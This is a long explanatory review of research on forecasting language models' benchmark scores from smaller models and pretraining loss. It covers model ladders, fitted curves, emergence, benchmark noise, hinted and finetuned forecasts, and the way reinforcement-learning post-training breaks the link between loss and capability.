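Bhagia and colleagues suggest checking, before the target run starts, how predictable a benchmark is. They measured how much the answer loss of their largest ladder model varied over its last 10 checkpoints. Across 10 benchmarks, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second curve on the 7-billion-parameter target. The correlation falls to about 0.33 without WinoGrande, a pronoun-resolution test that the team had left out of the main results as too noisy. The check can therefore be used to identify a very noisy benchmark, but it is a weak guide to the rest.

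Adding larger models to the ladder generally reduced errors more than training small ones for longer. The MMLU error for the smaller target rose from 1.3% to about 12% when the ladder used only 0.1% of the target's compute. The same 16 models also gave forecasts for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which used about 220 times as much compute as the whole ladder. Errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

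All these forecasts are for ranked classification. Many published scores come from a format in which the model sees the lettered options and picks a letter. Small models do no better than chance in that format, so the ladder gives no data for the second curve. Bhagia and colleagues could forecast MMLU scores in that format to within 0.4 points, but only by fitting the second curve to each target model's own checkpoints, which required about half of the smaller target's run and a quarter of the larger one's.

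### Forecasting an average instead of a single score

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis et al., 2024) used the 104 models described earlier to forecast both loss and the average error rate over 17 benchmarks. It calculated the loss on web text from compute and tokens per parameter, then converted that loss to an error rate with the exponential formula above.

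They fitted the loss curve to five models with up to 411 million parameters, which together took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. For the error curve they added a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the total to 2.7 × 10²⁰. Training the main target, the 6.9-billion-parameter model from their loss forecasts, took about 20 times that total. The forecast of average error rate was off by 0.05% of the true value for this model and by 3.6% for the over-trained 1.4-billion-parameter target.

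The 0.05% error was partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues trained the larger target on other collections of text, the same method gave errors of 0.14% and 2.94%. When they removed the largest of the six models from the second fit, the 0.05% error rose to 10.64%. That model accounts for about 90% of the compute in the fit. Without it, the loss forecasts were still accurate, with errors of about 0.7% for both targets.

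Forecasts for single benchmarks were far worse. The table gives the error as a share of the true error rate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

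Errors on individual benchmarks partly cancel when the scores are averaged, so the average follows a smooth curve even when the individual scores do not. An accurate forecast of the average therefore gives little assurance that a forecast for any one skill will be accurate.

From 46 candidate benchmarks, Gadre and colleagues kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. They found that adding harder benchmarks did not invalidate the forecasts, but their headline figures apply to skills that small models had already begun to show.

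### Pretraining loss and a straight line

In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) forecast benchmark scores from pretraining loss, which they measured on held-out text from five domains, including code and mathematics. They used 12 small models, with 43 million to 3 billion parameters, to forecast the scores of two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion. All the models were trained on the same mix of data. Training the small models took 1.1 × 10²² operations, about 22% of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% of the compute for both larger models combined. This is a much larger share than Bhagia and colleagues used.

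Their second curve is a straight line:

P(L) = w₀ + w₁·L

They fitted the line only to checkpoints that scored at least 5 points above chance, because a benchmark score usually stays flat until the loss falls below some threshold. The line explained an average of 93% of the variation across six benchmarks. Sigmoids gave worse forecasts in early trials. A straight line would eventually predict scores above 100%, but the target models used only 5 and 10 times as much compute as the largest ladder model. Because the range was this short, the team could also use a first curve without a floor.

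On the six benchmarks, which included science questions, trivia and Python programming, the forecasts were within 5% of the true scores for the smaller target and 10% for the larger. Forecasts fitted directly to compute were less accurate. Chen and colleagues explain that two runs with equal compute can score quite differently, depending on model size, token count and learning-rate schedule, while models with similar losses tend to have similar scores however they were trained.

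This conflicts with the preference for answer loss. When Chen and colleagues tried answer loss and a sigmoid on their own data, the forecasts were poor. They had far fewer checkpoints than Meta used to fit such a curve for Llama 3, which they think explains much of the difference. The amount of data and the distance to the target may matter as much as the choice of loss.

Average loss predicted scores less well when the data mix varied. More code in the training text can raise the loss on prose and lower the loss on code, so the model's abilities change while the average stays the same. Chen and colleagues therefore forecast a separate loss for each of five domains and used a tiny neural network to turn these losses into a score. They trained small models with 0% to 50% code and forecast the scores of 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models trained on various mixes. Most errors were within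 10%. Errors on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, were 20% to 30%, because scores rose from below 12 to over 28 between 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and they had trained almost no models in that range.

The separate losses did not help when every model trained on the same data mix, because they rose and fell together and so added no information. Forecasting five numbers instead of one also gave more chances for error.

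### Two developers' forecasts

OpenAI's 2023 forecast for GPT-4 skipped the intermediate loss. The benchmark was HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions and automatic tests check them. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that pass. OpenAI fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants and C is training compute. The left-hand side works much like a loss, since it is the average surprise at seeing an attempt succeed. With natural logarithms, a value of 2 corresponds to a typical pass rate of 14%, a value of 1 to 37% and a value of 0.5 to 61%.

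The fit used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI recorded the forecast before training ended. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems because a problem that a small model never solves has a pass rate of zero, whose logarithm is infinite. It sorted the other problems into six groups by difficulty for smaller models and published a chart for the third easiest, where the forecast was very close. It reported that its forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

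The forecast therefore covered only problems that small models could sometimes solve. OpenAI gave no forecast for problems that only a much larger model could solve, though those would matter most for warning of new abilities.

Direct forecasts can work better than Chen and colleagues found if all the models have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a law with two constants then describes accuracy as a function of compute, for models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. Fixing the ratio removes one of the main reasons that models with equal compute differ in accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues, whose ladder varied the ratio, had average errors of over 30 points when they merged their two steps into one formula.

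Meta used both steps for Llama 3 405B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained models with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations and found the best model size for each amount of compute. It fitted a straight line relating compute to those models' loss on the correct answers to ARC-Challenge. It then fitted a sigmoid relating that loss to accuracy, using the small models and Llama 2 models.

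The forecast used the Llama 2 models because they were large enough to show accuracy at low losses that the small models could not reach. Llama 2 had a different data mix and tokenizer, so the forecast relied on the assumption that the relationship between answer loss and accuracy would be the same across training recipes.

Training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 3,800 times as many as the largest run in the first fit. Meta reports that its forecast only slightly underestimated the model's ARC-Challenge score, but doesn't give the size of the error. Bhagia and colleagues missed by 10 points on the same benchmark while extrapolating only about 80-fold from their largest ladder run. The benchmark's ceiling may partly explain Meta's better result. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% in 2023, and if Llama 3 was also near the top, the sigmoid would be almost flat there, so even a sizeable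 error in the forecast loss would barely change the forecast score. Meta published this forecast for only one benchmark.

### Forecasts from models that already exist

A forecaster without the compute to train a ladder of models can use other people's models. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built scaling laws from about 100 public models without training any. One curve cannot fit every model family, because some families reach a given score with far less compute than others. Ruan assumes that a few underlying capabilities determine a model's scores on all benchmarks, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

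Suppose two model families are placed on a single measure of capability. At 10²³ operations, one family has a capability of 2.0 and gains 1.0 with each tenfold increase in compute, while the other has 1.5 and gains 0.8. At 10²⁵ operations they would reach 4.0 and 3.1. One curve, fitted to models from both families, then converts capability to accuracy. Adding a new family requires only enough models to estimate its capability at 10²³ operations and its gain per tenfold increase in compute.

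With this approach, several abilities that seem to appear suddenly at large scale follow smooth sigmoids that can be predicted from small models. Ruan also reports precise predictions of how well GPT-4 and similar models perform as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, from their scores on simpler benchmarks. The method extends to techniques applied after training, such as prompting a model to reason step by step. Predicting agent scores from other scores can avoid a costly evaluation, but it requires a finished model. A forecast made before training must also rely on the model family's conversion from compute to capability.

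*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fitted curve with a neural network called NeuNeu. It predicts the benchmark score at any later point in a run from the early scores, the compute between those measurements, and the probability that the model being trained assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of held-out text. Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on public records of 144 runs, which covered 24 datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run had scores on 66 benchmarks, giving 9,504 score histories.

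Researchers tested NeuNeu on new random seeds, a dataset left out of its training, and other model families, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Each forecast used scores from the first 20% of the run to predict the other 80%. The average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for sigmoids fitted separately to each benchmark. On 13 benchmarks absent from its training, NeuNeu also predicted scores more accurately than sigmoids fitted to those benchmarks.

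The comparison is not entirely like for like. Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoids the true later loss, which a real forecaster would not have, but no scores from the run itself. They gave NeuNeu a fifth of the run's scores but not the later loss. Those scores accounted for most of NeuNeu's improvement over the sigmoids, since a version of the network that used no losses achieved about 90% of it. A version that used average loss did no better. The probabilities of individual tokens supplied the remaining 10%, which suggests that averaging discards useful information.

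Even simple guesses do fairly well on these benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, always predicting the average score of the training runs gave an error of 5.3 points, compared with 3.2 for the sigmoid and 1.4 for NeuNeu. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoids and 50% for random guessing. Its ranges were meant to contain 80% of the true scores and contained 77.6%, so its stated uncertainty was about right. All 66 benchmarks involve choosing among answers, and Hu and colleagues warn that tasks in which a model writes its own answer may behave differently.

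*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also finds that average loss can be a poor predictor of benchmark scores within a single run. In its extrapolations of OLMo-3-7B's ARC-Challenge accuracy during pretraining, the typical error was 13 percentage points for an exponential curve fitted to loss, 7 for a sigmoid fitted to loss, and 2 for a curve fitted to a proxy metric other than loss.

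## Why do many benchmark forecasts fail, and what controls help?

Many benchmark forecasts fail because scores on individual benchmarks often don't follow a simple curve as loss falls. Lourie and colleagues re-examined the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues tested their models. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

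The 39% figure comes from a strict test. The tasks with a late, steep rise fit a sigmoid better than a straight line, and Bhagia and colleagues made some good forecasts with sigmoids. Gadre and colleagues' largest model also had only 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks may have been too hard for any of their models to show a trend. But the tasks were standard benchmarks, so a forecaster who picks one without checking it has a good chance of picking one that is hard to forecast.

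### How the set-up changes the trend

The text used to measure loss can change which models seem better, even when the models and their benchmark scores stay the same. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama fell on the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better, because they reached the same scores at a higher loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner by one measure of loss and the C4 models by the other.

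Ten of the tasks also appear in a second study, which used other model designs, prompts and answer formats. Three of them showed clearly different trends in the two studies:

- CommonsenseQA scores improved steadily in the second study but rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results, which used a version with fewer answer options.
- MMLU scores improved in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise.
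- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared over the wider range in Gadre and colleagues' data.

Lourie and colleagues left out another task, Social IQa, because the software that Gadre and colleagues used had the wrong answers marked as correct.

### Averages and single tasks

An average over many tasks is usually easier to forecast than a single score, as Gadre and colleagues found, but the accuracy depends on the tasks. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used models with up to about 1 billion parameters to forecast the scores of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 30 benchmarks. Their forecasts of the average score were off by 2.3% of the true value across all 30 benchmarks and by 0.8% across 19 knowledge tests. The error was 29.5% across four programming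 tests and 46% across six mathematics tests.

Averaging across tasks helps when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Small models can barely do mathematics or programming tasks, so forecasts for those tasks probably err in the same direction. Some single tests were also easier to forecast than the overall average, such as Social IQa, where the error was 0.4%.

### Smooth progress that looks sudden

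Many benchmarks give credit only for a complete answer. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model has the same chance of getting each step right. Its chance of completing the task is then the per-step chance raised to the tenth power.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 1.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 | 5.6 |
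| 0.80 | 0.107 | 21 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 120 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 is a large improvement, but it adds only about five correct answers out of 200, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 50. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly. The weakest model would need about 10,000 questions to get ten right, so measuring it properly would take a much larger test.

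*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such an ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, 2023) argued that sudden jumps in benchmark scores come mainly from how answers are scored. They assume that a model's loss per token, L, falls smoothly as the model grows. The chance of getting all ℓ tokens of an answer right, e^(−ℓL), then rises sharply when ℓ is large. If the score is instead the number of wrong tokens, its expected value is about ℓ(1 − e^(−L)), which falls gradually.

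"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped in the larger models when only fully correct answers counted, but the number of wrong digits fell steadily as models grew. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the all-or-nothing rule.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined claims of emergence, meaning sudden jumps in ability as models grow, on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of these claims relied on one of two scoring rules, an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice grade of 1 or 0. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jumps disappeared when the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, replaced the multiple-choice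 grade.

Even where this argument is right, it does not solve the forecaster's problem. Someone who wants to know whether a model can complete a ten-step task has to convert the smooth quantity back into a pass rate, and the conversion magnifies errors. If the true success rate per step is 95% and the forecast is 93%, the forecast for the whole task is 48% instead of 60%. This calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which real steps are not, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

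### Does emergence survive a better score?

Later researchers found that some jumps remain even with a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, using accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found a jump on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored models by probability. They add that in many practical settings, people care about the all-or-nothing result.

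A jump can also occur in some training runs and not in others. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained on addition, differing only in their random seeds, fell into two separate groups. This happened even under a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Suppose 30% of the runs at some size learn a skill completely and the rest do not learn it. The average score over many runs is 30% and can rise smoothly with size, but a developer who trains one large model will get a score near 0% or 100%. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same combination of gradual averages and split results.

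Some tasks also require a model of at least a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. The task is artificial, so the result shows that such thresholds are possible but not how common they are in ordinary benchmarks.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single run. It is still unknown which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism. A practical test for forecasters is to plot a continuous score first. If it is smooth across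 the ladder, they can extend the trend. If it bends, results from small models before the bend are of little use for predicting scores beyond it.

### The effect of wrong options

A multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* measured how much this reduces predictability. For five model families and 12 benchmarks, it calculated how closely the score on each question followed training compute within a family. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the right answer by the total for all the listed options reduced that share to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score did not restore them, because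 it also depends on the wrong options.

The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, probably because better models put more probability on plausible answers in general. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by many factors of ten. Averaging over questions does not remove the problem, because the score on each question depends on whether one particular wrong option becomes more probable than the right one. The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend to every option of every question, but they did not test whether such trends extrapolate.

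### Scores that fall and then recover

On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. A forecaster who extends this decline to even larger models can be badly wrong, because the trend may reverse.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 uses a task called Hindsight Neglect to illustrate that some abilities remain hard to predict. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. For example, a man accepts a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The model has to say whether he made the right decision. He did not, because the bet loses $89.50 on average. Accuracy on such questions fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

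One possible explanation is that larger models first got better at noticing the outcome, which is misleading here, and only later learned to work out the odds. Lourie and colleagues call this a structural break, meaning that the formula for one part of the curve does not apply to the rest. A curve fitted to the earlier models would have contained no information about the second ability, so neither a better fitting method nor more small models would have fixed the forecast.

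### A ladder at chance level

If every model in the ladder scores near zero, very different curves fit the scores equally well. Take two sigmoids in the logarithm of compute, one centred at 10²² operations and the other, half as steep, at 10²⁴:

| Training compute | Accuracy, steeper curve | Accuracy, shallower curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10²³ | 95% | 18% |

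On either curve, models at the two lower budgets would answer between zero and about three of 1,000 test questions correctly. No realistic measurement at those budgets could distinguish the curves, but their forecasts differ by 77 points.

Small models' benchmark scores can be a poor guide to those of larger models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the accuracy of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The curve predicted close to 100% accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. On Marin's Delphi ladder, every model trained with less than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, while the model trained with 10²³ operations scored 25.9%.

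### Noise, saturation and leaked questions

Scores also change for reasons unrelated to scale. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last checkpoints, divided by the average score. ARC-Challenge accuracy spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, although the model was hardly changing. Across the 30 benchmarks, noise in the target model's scores explained about 43% of the variation in forecast errors.

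BoolQ is an extreme case. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that models tend to swing between favouring the more common answer and the less common one, so the score depends on when training stops. In the largest ladder model that Bhagia and colleagues trained, the standard deviation of BoolQ accuracy over the last 10 checkpoints was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 for MMLU. They left BoolQ out of their forecasts because scores did not rise steadily with scale. Hu and colleagues found that sigmoids missed BoolQ scores by 6.5 points on average, hardly better than the 7.0 points from always guessing the average score.

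Forecasts can also fail near the top of the scale, where scores saturate. Many fitted curves rise towards 100%, but errors in the answer key can lower the real ceiling. In 20 of MMLU's 57 subjects, at least 5% of the questions contain errors. If 5% of the marked answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a curve that rises towards 100% will overshoot. Near the ceiling, models also differ by only a few questions. On a 500-question test, scores of 96% and 97% are five questions apart.

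Leaked test questions raise scores without any gain in ability. If a model would score 40% on unseen questions but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test, it scores 46%. The curve is distorted further if larger models memorise more of the leaked questions. In the study of wrong options, one model family, INCITE, deviated slightly from the others, and the researchers suspected that its training data had included benchmark questions. Deliberately training on benchmark tasks can have a similar effect. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), earlier work found that training on the test or target task after pretraining can make scores look more predictable. The effect of such training also varies over time, since developers train more on benchmark-like tasks in some years than in others.

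### Scores with less noise

Heineman and colleagues tried replacing accuracy with a continuous score, bits per byte on the right answers. They again used models of up to about 1 billion parameters to forecast the 13-billion-parameter model. The table gives forecast errors as a percentage of the true value.

| Benchmark | Error for the usual score | Error for bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% |
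| MBPP (short Python programs) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Social IQa | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 7.6% | 27.8% |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 2.3% | 0.4% |

Bits per byte gave a smaller error on 73% of the benchmarks. The gains were largest on mathematics and programming, where small models rarely produce a complete correct answer but still assign it more probability as they improve. However, the comparison makes bits per byte look better than it is, because the two errors are for different quantities. Even if a forecast of bits per byte on GSM8K is within 5.9%, it must still be converted to estimate how many problems the model will solve.

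Averaging the scores of each small model's last few checkpoints is a remedy that takes less compute. It reduced the error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks and cut the error on GSM8K, measured in bits per byte, from 7.5% to 3.9%.

Dropping noisy questions can also help. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's subjects by signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the spread of scores between different models with the noise within one model's run. A subset of 16 subjects had a better ratio than the full test and less noise in the target model's scores. Half of the 20 subjects with many faulty questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, so the measure may also help find bad questions. But a subset may no longer measure what the forecaster wanted to know.

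Olmo 3's developers used the same ratio to choose their benchmarks. They replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where they could and removed some yes-or-no benchmarks, including BoolQ. They kept CruxEval, which asks a model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, but reported it separately because it would have made their average too noisy.

### Finetuning small models to reveal a skill early

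Snell and colleagues tried to forecast when a skill will appear by using models that do not yet have it. They finetuned small models, giving them extra training on examples of the task. The finetuned models began to score above chance at a higher pretraining loss, so the skill appeared in weaker models. With more examples, it appeared at a still higher loss.

They describe the score as flat until the loss falls to a threshold T and rising in a straight line after that:

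Score = B + A·max(T − L, 0)

T(n) = c + k·(log n)^α

Here n is the number of finetuning examples, B is the score before the skill appears and A is the rate of improvement afterwards. The constants are fitted to many finetuning runs, and n is then reduced to the handful of examples in an ordinary test prompt. The resulting T is the forecast of the loss at which a model without finetuning will begin to improve.

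They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. Forecasts succeeded up to 4.3 times the compute in advance on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

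The 0.1-nat limit is loose. On Besiroglu and colleagues' curve, a model with 7 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter needs about six times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1 nats, which is more than the method's best lead. A forecast could therefore pass this test without giving useful warning, although many were much closer than the limit. The method's best lead is also much shorter than the thousandfold extrapolation in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores, but that forecast covered only problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

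Snell and colleagues also forecast scores on APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the three Llama 2 models scored between 0.04% and 0.16%. Their formula implied that scores would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, for models trained with the same recipe. Nobody can check this forecast because Meta did not release a Llama 2 model of that size.

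### Giving small models part of the answer

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier instead of changing the model. They show the model part of a worked solution, either the beginning or the whole solution with some words hidden. The hint level H is the fraction revealed, so H = 0 is the original test. They generate or reword solutions so the hints don't contain the final answer. Accuracy rose smoothly with H, even for models that scored near zero without hints.

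They fit one curve to every model at every hint level. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), it is

Accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃))

F is the flat score of models that cannot do the task, and B and A are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid. The ratio β₂/β₁ converts hints into an equivalent increase in compute. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, revealing half the solution would have the same effect on the score as using about 30 times (10^1.5) the compute. Small models with hints therefore provide data on the part of the curve that larger models will reach without hints. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

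The third kind of hint, used for Delphi, lets a stronger model that can see the solution influence the choice of each token. With these hints, a curve fitted to models with at most 10²⁰ operations forecast the 10²³ model's GSM8K accuracy to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models with up to 10²² operations. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

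Noise remains a serious problem even with hints. The original Delphi ladder had only one random seed for most compute budgets, and forecasts from those runs alone missed by 10.2 points on average. After the team trained more copies and averaged their scores, the error fell to 3.3 points. On Delphi, beyond a tenfold extrapolation, forecasts from the two simpler hints were too low when words were hidden and too high when the opening was shown. Averaging the two was much better than using either, but this may not hold on another ladder.

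The method needs a verified written solution for every question. The evidence for it is also narrow, because Delphi is the only one of the five families designed as a ladder with a single data recipe. The team tested finished models whose scores were already known, and nobody has published a hinted forecast before a large run.

Someone who only needs to choose between models may not need a score forecast. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that all scored below 1% on AIME, and could rank them about as accurately from one attempt per question with hints as from five attempts without hints. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* ranks models by how they process expert solutions, without having them write their own. It covers graduate-level science and olympiad programming, where earlier benchmark scaling laws had not been tested.

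### Conditions under which forecasts have held

The successful forecasts have several conditions in common:

- **Base models.** Post-training can raise a score without any change in pretraining compute, so a curve fitted to compute misses it. Bhagia and colleagues tested their forecasts on OLMo 2 models at the end of the main pretraining stage, before the developers changed the training data.
- **One recipe.** Hu and colleagues fitted sigmoids to one set of models and applied them to others with different data, sizes and designs. The errors were about four times as large as on new runs of the original recipe.
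- **Fixed prompts and scoring.** Bhagia and colleagues gave every model the same five worked examples in the prompt and scored every answer by ranked classification. The number of answer options or the answer format can be enough to change the trend, as the two CommonsenseQA results show.
- **A ladder above chance.** Gadre and colleagues left out tasks on which their small models scored too close to chance, and Chen and colleagues did the same with checkpoints. Hints or finetuning can extend a forecast to harder tasks, but so far only on a few benchmarks.
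- **Enough questions.** At 50% accuracy, chance in the choice of questions gives a standard error of 2.2 points on a 500-question test and 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Size does not guarantee a good test, though. Heineman and colleagues found that some benchmarks separated models better with a tenth of their questions.
- **Repeated measurements.** Averages over the last few checkpoints reduce noise within a run, and averages over several seeds reduce the differences between runs.
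- **Averages over varied tasks.** Errors cancel best when the tasks test different skills and small models can already do some of each. The 46% error on the average of six mathematics tests came from a set that met neither condition.

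## Does a loss forecast say how capable the finished model will be?

A loss forecast describes a base model, but nearly everyone uses models that have gone through post-training. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training that matters most for benchmark scores. In RL, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers use RL mainly to teach models to reason at length before they answer.

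RL leaves the pretraining loss unchanged, because developers measure that loss on the base model. A reasoning model scores higher by writing many tokens before it answers, and OpenAI acknowledges that this greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. Two finished models can therefore have the same loss and very different scores. A fitted curve that converts loss into a score works only for models with similar post-training, so a forecaster has to refit it whenever the post-training changes.

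### Equal losses, unequal scores

The clearest figures come from Kaplan's post of 4 December 2026, which compared the losses of Claude and OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch scales the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scores 130 on AECI. The table combines Kaplan's figures, as reported by IT之家, with the public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

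| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

The two indices agree to within about 2 points. Epoch gives an uncertainty range for each score, and the ranges for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 do not overlap, so noise is unlikely to explain their order. The score difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet is small enough to be noise, but the difference between 3.5 and 3.7 is not.

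A forecaster in early 2025 could have used GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to estimate how much AECI rises as loss falls. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and AECI rose by 10 points. The loss of o3 is 0.002 below GPT-4o's, so at that rate o3 would score less than 1 point above GPT-4o. It scored 22 points above. The rate may be reasonable for other models that, like GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, answer without long reasoning, though two models are little evidence for any rate.

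According to thezvi, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 scores 152 on the public ECI, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

### Loss as a guide and as a limit

Pachocki's case for loss rests on the view that pretraining creates abilities that are hard to predict, and that later methods such as RL draw them out for particular uses. He supports this with OpenAI's history. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI then developed further to build its reasoning models. The mathematics results of 2026 followed another fall in loss.

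On this view, o3's high score is not a counterexample, because RL drew out abilities that pretraining had already created. Pachocki adds that loss stays useful for longer than any benchmark. The tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and today's tests would have been meaningless for the older models.

Pachocki expects new abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70 but cannot name them, just as nobody foresaw the earlier thresholds, and he thinks that nobody may be testing for them yet. His forecast is therefore hard to check, because almost any striking new ability in a model at that loss would seem to confirm it.

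thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but points out that lower loss may not have caused them, because many things about the models improve over time. OpenAI's RL and its supply of compute also changed between 2023 and 2026, and a chart of 13 models from one company cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of loss.

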